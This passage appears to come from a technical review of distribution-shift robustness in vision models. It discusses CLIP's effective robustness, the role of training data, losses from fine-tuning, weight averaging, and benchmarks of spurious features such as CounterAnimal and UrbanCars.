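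The eight CLIP models differed in training compute by a factor of nearly a hundred, but all of them had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models, so size alone can't explain the difference. Radford and colleagues left the cause open, since CLIP also differed from the ImageNet models in its data, training objective and zero-shot use. Later work points mainly to the data, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of training examples as the sole cause.

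CLIP lost most of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet. They kept the image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the close copy, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Effective robustness fell by much more than shifted accuracy did, because higher ordinary accuracy raises the shifted accuracy predicted from the line. On the invented line above, that prediction would rise from about 52% to 66%.

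The natural interpretation is that the classifier gained the extra 9.2 points by learning spurious correlations that hold only in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues considered this explanation but had no confident answer. They cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data.

Effective robustness compares average accuracies, so the 75% figure can show that CLIP depends less than ImageNet models do on whatever the seven shifts disturb, but it can't identify the cues that CLIP uses. If cows usually stand on grass in web photographs, in ImageNet and in the shifted test sets, a model that recognised cows by the grass would do well on all of them and could have high effective robustness.

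### Which test is in-distribution for a web model?

The effective robustness calculation uses ImageNet accuracy as in-distribution accuracy. This is correct for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on web data, so the standard ImageNet test set is already somewhat out of distribution for it.

Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on captioned web photographs, while a model trained on the web photographs scores 60% and 70%, respectively. Both score 55% on ImageNetV2. Whichever dataset is the reference, the model trained on the other one looks more robust, because it has lower accuracy on the reference but the same accuracy on ImageNetV2.

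Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in practice in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), which compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when it was plotted against accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures.

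Models other than CLIP can also show effective robustness. Miller and colleagues had already applied ordinary ImageNet classifiers zero-shot to CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all have counterparts in ImageNet. The classifiers lost less accuracy on a newer copy of CIFAR-10 than expected from the line for CIFAR-10 models. The same kind of classifier defines the baseline when ImageNet is the reference. CLIP was only slightly above the line in this test.

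Shi and colleagues proposed using both in-distribution tests to predict shifted accuracy:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. On CIFAR-10.2, one of the copies of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.6 points when the calculation used both references. The typical prediction error fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. Adding a second reference always improves the fit somewhat, but this improvement is large. CLIP's gains also shrank under the new measure.

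Their method assumes that both reference tests are closer to every model's training data than the shifted test is. This seems reasonable for sketches, but less so for ImageNetV2, which resembles ImageNet much more closely than YFCC does. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) still uses ImageNet as the only reference test. It finds that zero-shot CLIP models are more robust than supervised models when the CLIP models are trained on any of six large image-text datasets, but not when they are trained on captioned ImageNet images.

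Both choices can be defended because they answer different questions. ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable reference for predicting which of two classifiers that score equally on ImageNet will do better on new pictures, and CLIP does have an advantage there. Testing whether CLIP's training makes a model generalise further beyond its own data requires a reference that represents that data, and the evidence for CLIP on this question is much weaker.

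The shifted tests raise a similar problem. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of drawings and paintings, so a web-trained model may have seen thousands of sketches in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on different parts of LAION, a public collection of web images with text. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, the model trained only on natural photographs was much closer in effective robustness to an ImageNet model than the model trained on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, was.

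### When better models do worse

The line itself also needs an explanation. If models exploit shortcuts, some should gain accuracy on ordinary test data in ways that lower their accuracy on shifted data, and the line should sometimes slope downward.

The bird example can produce a negative or a positive slope. On ordinary pictures, a model that follows the background scores 95% and one that follows shape scores 90%. The background model would score only 50% if the shift broke the link between bird and background. So among models that follow different cues, higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. But if all the models follow shape and differ only in how well they recognize it, ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together.

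Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model of the upward line. There are two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one a given linear classifier uses, so this movement barely affects its accuracy. That leaves

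Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a transformation similar to the logit. The slope is the same for every classifier. But the result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers, and Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that broke the line. When a shortcut fails, the data also change in a direction that the models have learned to use, so this theory gives no reason to expect a line there.

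They also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which a model has to detect tumours. The shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from training. Models that scored 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the shifted one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same data. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the training images. As training went on, ordinary accuracy usually rose a little while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. This wider range of models made the downward slope obvious.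 An upward slope also appeared, which suggests that training improves both accuracies up to a point and then improves one while reducing the other.

Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations to some extent. One was Waterbirds, where the training runs reached their best ordinary accuracy and their best shifted accuracy at different times. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they selected. When they kept only the Camelyon17 models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. When the correlation is inverse, researchers who pick the model with the best ordinary accuracy may discard the one that would do best under the shift.

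More training data does not always help. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a network memorises wrong training labels. In one experiment they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, flipped some of the labels, and trained networks until they made no training errors. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests rose together when few labels were flipped, but when many were flipped, models that did better on the ordinary test did worse on the shifted one.

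They obtained a similar result from more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region was linked to the label. The line sloped downward when half of the labels were subject to noise and the networks fitted all the labels. It sloped upward when the labels were clean and, less strongly, when training stopped before the networks had fitted every noisy label. In these experiments, a shortcut without label noise did not make the line slope downward.

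They argue that a network can only fit a wrong label by using features unrelated to the task. Each of these features has little effect on ordinary pictures, but a shift that alters many of them at once can change the network's answer. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with a linear model and noisy labels, adding training data kept raising accuracy on ordinary data while lowering it on shifted data.

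This is a general warning about adding data, but it may not apply to CLIP. Web captions are noisy, but the effect depends on the model memorising the noise, and Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a major concern with a dataset as large as theirs.

### Tests that leave the shortcut working

Accuracy on the line may be so common because the usual test sets leave intact the shortcuts that models rely on. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line. They conclude that these datasets are probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for data in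 which a real event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

By that criterion, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet look like weak tests of shortcut reliance, since models fit the line closely on both. CLIP's position above the line on such sets would then be poor evidence about shortcuts. However, an upward trend depends on which models researchers compare as well as the test set. In the bird example, if all the models relied on shape, they would produce an upward trend even though the shifted test broke the link between bird and background.

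An upward trend across a whole test set can also hide a downward trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches a shifted test set for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. On widely used benchmarks, these subsets sometimes contained more than half of the test set, and their examples had recognisable content in common. Any such search will probably find a few examples by chance, but chance would not easily produce these results.

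Using worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy doesn't restore a dependable line either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers cases where the link between data source and label changes, as it might if one hospital began to treat more of the severe cases. Across five training runs, a small sample, worst-group accuracy on ordinary data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change. The size of the change was a strong predictor, but it can't be measured from an ordinary test set because it depends on where people will use the model.

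## Where the robustness of large pretrained vision models comes from

CLIP differed in at least six ways from the ImageNet models that it outperformed under distribution shift. Some of its versions were larger. It trained on far more images, which came from all over the web and had captions instead of class labels. It used a contrastive objective, learning to match images with their captions, and it classified images zero-shot from written prompts. Any of these differences might explain its effective robustness.

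Model size is the easiest explanation to set aside, because both small and large CLIP models were well above the line for ImageNet models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined the other five explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

On the amount of data, they cite experiments in which Taori, Miller and their colleagues trained models on random subsets of a dataset, which moved the models along the line but not off it. A random subset has the same mix of pictures as the whole, so the experiments changed only the size of the training set. Their results suggest that a dataset as large as CLIP's but collected in the same way as ImageNet would have produced a more accurate model with no effective robustness. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments only made datasets smaller.

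### The same images with and without captions

Testing the effect of captions requires images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an older release of the dataset listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, and for 94% of them the text contains the name of the class.

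They then trained a CLIP model on these images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same kind of image network on the images and their class labels. On most of the shifted tests, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models. Giving the new CLIP model OpenAI's trained text network made it more accurate but added no effective robustness. The comparison is limited to rather inaccurate models, since the CLIP model classified only 31.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

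In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web photographs of YFCC-15M but removed nearly all of the language. They started with an image network trained on the photographs alone to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and trained a classifier with that class as the label. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

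The contrastive objective didn't help by itself either. Several image networks trained contrastively on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. The researchers also ran over a hundred tests of prompts with different phrasings and class names, some with random words around the name. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

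That leaves the images as the explanation, which fits a result from Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They took an ordinary classifier trained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million labelled images, and applied it zero-shot to ImageNet by matching the two lists of classes. The classifier had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, although it had trained without captions. Andreassen and colleagues took this as a sign that zero-shot use is important. The two explanations overlap, since a zero-shot model is one that has not trained on ImageNet.

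Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of the web images, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other respects, and the experiments establish only that the choice of images causes the difference in robustness. Fang and colleagues also used ImageNet as the only reference test, and Shi and colleagues showed that this can favour models trained on other images.

### Different sources help with different shifts

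In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining web sources makes a model more robust, as it should if diversity is what matters. They used six sources of captioned images, including YFCC, LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps, which is drawn from Reddit. They trained CLIP models on each source, using 5 to 15 million examples.

No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2. Each advantage may come from a resemblance between the training images and the test images. For example, RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that people posted themselves, which may look more like ObjectNet's varied scenes than stock photographs do.

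Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million examples from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The effective robustness of these models fell between that of models trained on 15 million examples from either source alone, and it shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. Training on all 30 million examples gave practically the same effective robustness as the half-and-half mixture, despite using twice as much data. So adding the worse source to the better one reduced effective robustness.

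A mixture of two sources contains a wider range of pictures than either source, yet it gave less effective robustness than the better source alone, which counts against a simple version of the diversity explanation. The result makes more sense if effective robustness depends on how much of the training data resembles the shifted test. A dataset that is half LAION contains a smaller share of whatever in LAION helps with sketches than LAION alone does.

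### Were the sketches new to the model?

The resemblance is closest when the pretraining data include images in the test's style, as web data do for sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* follows up an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions such as paintings, clip art and sketches, including millions of sketches.

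For the new experiment, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole category. They started with about 200 million images from LAION and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as a photograph does, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the validation images accepted for each category belonged there. This discarded most of the images as too uncertain and left about 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two categories.

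Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher than with the random sample. The relative loss on renditions hardly changed when the comparison was repeated with as few as 4 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

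The model trained on natural images still classified 17.8% of the renditions correctly, so it generalised to some extent. This figure may be a little too high. If 2% of the images in LAION-Natural are misclassified, that is more than a million images, and some may be drawings.

The experiment does not explain all of CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, the model trained on natural images had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings can't explain CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs, with more varied angles and backgrounds than ImageNet's, may also include images similar to those in these tests, but nobody has yet removed such photographs from the training data to check. That would be harder than removing drawings, because an unusual camera angle is harder to define than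 a sketch.

### A shift that the web doesn't cover

If coverage explains CLIP's robustness, then CLIP should do badly under a shift that is rare on the web. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) had already tested something close to this in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added random pixel noise to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in ten increasing steps. They fitted a classifier to CLIP's outputs using clean digits and compared it with a network of CLIP's architecture trained from scratch on the digits.

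CLIP and the network trained from scratch did about equally well on clean digits. But with the weakest noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was more than 40 percentage points less accurate than the network trained from scratch, and models pretrained on ImageNet were also much more brittle. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because such noise is very rare in both CLIP's pretraining data and ImageNet. Results on rotated digits give some support for this explanation. Rotation is more common in photographs than this noise, and the pretrained models did only slightly worse than those trained from scratch under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation.

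The difference may also come partly from how the models were trained on digits. CLIP's image network stayed fixed and only a last layer was trained, while the other network adjusted all of its layers. Adding lightly noisy digits to the training data sometimes made the pretrained models much more robust, which suggests they could learn to handle the noise from examples.

### What fine-tuning takes away

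Even when pretraining data covers a shift, a model can later lose much of the benefit, as CLIP did when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet. To track this kind of decline, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned JFT-pretrained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then fell. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

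Accuracy on both the ordinary and shifted tests could rise while effective robustness fell. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would therefore preserve it, but could leave the model less accurate on both tests.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. When they fine-tuned a small ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved none of the effective robustness.

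Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer a more specific explanation. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes the features more for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data than for other inputs. The last layer then learns to fit the changed features and no longer fits the features of other inputs.

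A small invented example shows how this happens. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the correct output is 2 × (x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has already produced the perfect feature, x₁ + x₂, so the model only has to learn to multiply it by 2. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is 0. Linear probing learns the multiplier 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning adjusts two things together:

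output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose it starts from v = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. Because x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data, b₂ stays at 1. With small steps, v and b₁ both grow until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model is now correct on all the fine-tuning data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning avoids this error because v is already 2 when full fine-tuning starts, so the model already fits the data and its weights don't change.

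Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks and tested the methods on ten shifts, with these average accuracies:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They also measured how far the features moved in a network trained to classify animals. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and by 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The results of the combined method are stronger evidence, because it moved the features nearly twenty times less and had the best accuracy under the shifts.

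Linear probing isn't always more robust than full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues expected it to win only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, and full fine-tuning did better on ImageNetV2 and on another close copy of an existing test set. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains and found that linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). Part of the disagreement may be because keeping the pretrained features fixed helps if they already work for the shifted data, and they evidently didn't work for the noisy digits.

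Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image network fixed, so distorted features cannot explain the loss they observed either. Their new last layer must have used the existing features in a way that suited ImageNet better than the shifted tests.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to recover much of what fine-tuning loses. They fine-tuned CLIP as usual and then averaged each parameter with its value before fine-tuning:

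new weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × fine-tuned weights

An α of 0.5 worked well across most of their experiments. The result is a single network of the same size, so it costs nothing extra to run. For their largest CLIP model, they report these accuracies:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
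| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet and more accurate than the zero-shot model on the distribution shifts. On ImageNet-A, full fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4%, and averaging raised it to 79.9%.

Averaging restored only part of the effective robustness, because the averaged model's higher ImageNet accuracy also raises its predicted accuracy under distribution shift. A rough calculation using the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 puts effective robustness on that test at about 5.8 points for the zero-shot model, zero after full fine-tuning and 1.8 points after averaging. The averaged model is still the better choice in practice, since it scored 79.5% on ImageNetV2 and the zero-shot model only 70.5%.

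Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models seems to work because the two make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, averaging the weights was the same as averaging the models' outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted tests, so the average usually gave its answer when the two disagreed. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model was more confident, and the average usually gave that model's answer. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs when all layers are fine-tuned, and averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points normally gives results no better than chance. Averaging probably works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot weights, but there is no full explanation.

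The problem is hard to detect from ordinary test scores. In one comparison, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy under the distribution shifts by up to 8 points. Choosing the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy could therefore greatly reduce robustness for almost no gain on ImageNet.

The loss of robustness during fine-tuning may be visible inside the network. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that, in most of the robust zero-shot models, a few components of the image network's output are far larger than the rest. These components shrink during fine-tuning on ImageNet, and models trained only on ImageNet don't have them. When the researchers moved gradually from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned ones, the strength of these components closely followed effective robustness. This correlation doesn't show that the components cause the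 robustness.

Weight averaging has also been useful in language models, though for a somewhat different problem. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The early version gives more varied answers, the late one is more often right on its first attempt, and the averaged model keeps much of both advantages.

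### Larger datasets usually cover more

Someone who builds image classifiers might reply that the distinction between size and coverage matters little in practice, because collecting more data usually covers more situations. If a kind of picture makes up one in a million images on the web, a random sample the size of ImageNet will contain about one example, and a sample the size of CLIP's training set will contain about 400.

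The counts of renditions support this. By the strict classifiers, at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images (about 5,000) are renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images (about 16 million). The LAION set has roughly 3,000 times as many renditions because its share of them is about 20 times as high and the set is about 156 times as large.

Scale also makes examples of a rare category more useful. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions, such as drawings, to training sets of natural images, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. They had apparently learned something from natural images that carried over to renditions. But a few renditions still helped more than a much larger number of additional natural images.

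Even the finding that dataset size alone has no effect needs some qualification. Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness rose with the amount of pretraining data before levelling off, and larger networks had higher peaks. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that dataset size matters when the pretraining data come from a different source than the data that define the line. Nguyen and colleagues saw no such gain when they doubled the size of a web mixture, but they tested zero-shot models, whereas Andreassen and colleagues measured the peak during fine-tuning. It is unclear from these studies whether that difference explains the disagreement.

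For most users, accuracy under distribution shift matters more than effective robustness, and more data usually raises that accuracy even when effective robustness stays the same. So the reply is largely correct for someone who is choosing between a small and a large web dataset and expects to encounter images that are common on the web.

Collecting more data helps much less when the source lacks the kinds of images the user needs. If a web collection contains no images from a particular type of hospital scanner, ten times as many images from the same websites will probably not supply them. Someone has to compare the training data with the expected use to find such gaps, because the dataset's size doesn't reveal them. A dataset that covers many styles and camera angles can also still contain correlations such as the one between cows and grass.

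## Spurious features in large vision-language models

To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, researchers have to change that feature while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Several groups have done this with vision-language models, which process images together with text. These models include CLIP and newer systems such as GPT-4o, which can answer written questions about a picture.

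### Animals in unusual places

Most of the tests that made CLIP look robust, such as ImageNet-A, reflect the weaknesses of ImageNet models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the animals for which a small CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The final set has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

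All the other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups, but larger models generally lost less accuracy. The table lists five CLIP models from smallest to largest, all trained on the same two billion LAION images. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Image network | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds of a correct answer divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
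| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

As models get larger, the drop in accuracy on hard backgrounds halves in percentage points, mostly because larger models recognise animals better on every background. The hard backgrounds reduce the odds of a correct answer by nearly the same factor at every model size. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also have higher effective robustness, but the gain appears small when measured by odds.

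More data from the same source made little difference. Increasing the training set for ViT-B/16 from 400 million to two billion LAION images reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Training on two billion images from a more strictly filtered collection reduced it to 14.4 points.

ImageNet models lost less accuracy than most CLIP models. A network architecture also used in CLIP lost 10.0 points when trained on ImageNet. This comparison favours ImageNet models because the researchers chose the photographs by looking for CLIP's failures. ImageNet-A similarly disadvantages the kind of network used to build it.

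It is also unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the background. The small CLIP model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of vultures in trees, but a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) identifies the parts of a picture that influence CLIP's answer. CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel from the surrounding water in one picture, and mistook a jaguar for a cheetah in another even though its answer was based on the animal. So accuracy on the easy and hard groups doesn't reliably show whether a model used the background.

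### Two misleading cues in one picture

Composed images give researchers more control over which features appear together. In UrbanCars, each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, next to an object typical of one of them, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model classifies the car as urban or country. The car, background and object can each be urban or country, in any combination, which gives eight groups. A pickup truck, which counts as a country car, is hard to classify on a city street next to a traffic light because both spurious features, the background and the object, suggest an urban car.

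In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models zero-shot on UrbanCars, on ImageNet, and on CelebA, where gender is the only spurious feature. The models all match images with text, as CLIP does. They had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The prompts for UrbanCars named types of car, such as "sedan" or "pickup", because the word "urban" could have matched the street instead of the car.

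They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet and CelebA, but size was practically unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, where guessing would give 50%.

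Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the bias, but CelebA and UrbanCars differ in more than the number of spurious features. CelebA tests recognition of hair colour in real portraits, while UrbanCars tests recognition of car type in composed street and country scenes.

The 194 models also differ in many ways besides size, so correlations across them do not isolate its effect. To isolate it, the researchers compared every pair of models within 11 sets, 26 pairs in total. The models in each set had the same family, training data and image settings but different network sizes.

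| Test | Mean effect of the larger network | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

The average of −4.22 points is weak evidence that size does harm, because the pairs overlap and one set of four models accounts for six of the 26. From the smallest to the largest model in each set, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rises in four sets, stays the same in one and falls in six. Five of the six sets where it falls belong to SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on Google's WebLI dataset. Size may therefore do harm in some families and help slightly in others.

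Results can also vary erratically with size within a set of models. Four CLIP models trained on the same LAION data scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars, in order of size. Spurious features are not necessarily the cause of such swings. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of urban cars and 40% of country cars, whatever the surroundings. Neither spurious feature affects its answers, but its worst-group accuracy is 40% because it predicts "urban" too often. Zero-shot models are prone to this because nobody has used examples from the task to adjust the balance between the two answers.

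The choice of prompts affects how strongly UrbanCars accuracy correlates with model size and data size. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with the 80 prompt templates they had used for ImageNet, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The correlation with model size is still weak, but the increase makes the claim that model size is irrelevant less secure.

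*From What to How* (2025) uses a measure that doesn't depend on this balance. It is the probability that a model scores an image of a class higher than an image that shows only something associated with the class. Larger CLIP models consistently did better on this measure. They may be better at telling the core feature from a spurious one without being better at classifying the worst group zero-shot.

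In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for pictures where the background and object both agreed with the car, 0.49 where only the background disagreed, 0.25 where only the object disagreed, and 0.16 where both did. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly get better at using context. That would explain the pattern, but even the lowest correlation is positive, so larger models did not generally do worse than smaller ones when both features were misleading.

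### Does more or better data help?

The correlations with data size were between 0.50 and 0.61 in all these groups of pictures, which seems to conflict with the CounterAnimal result. The wide range of datasets may partly explain this. Models trained on only 13 million unfiltered examples averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group, so they had learned very little. Between 400 million and two billion LAION images, average worst-group accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 62.2%, about as small a change as on CounterAnimal.

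Sarridis and colleagues also report a large benefit from curation. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation, but the two averages cover different architectures, and DFNDR-2B came out of the same work as MobileCLIP2, a family of models with its own training method.

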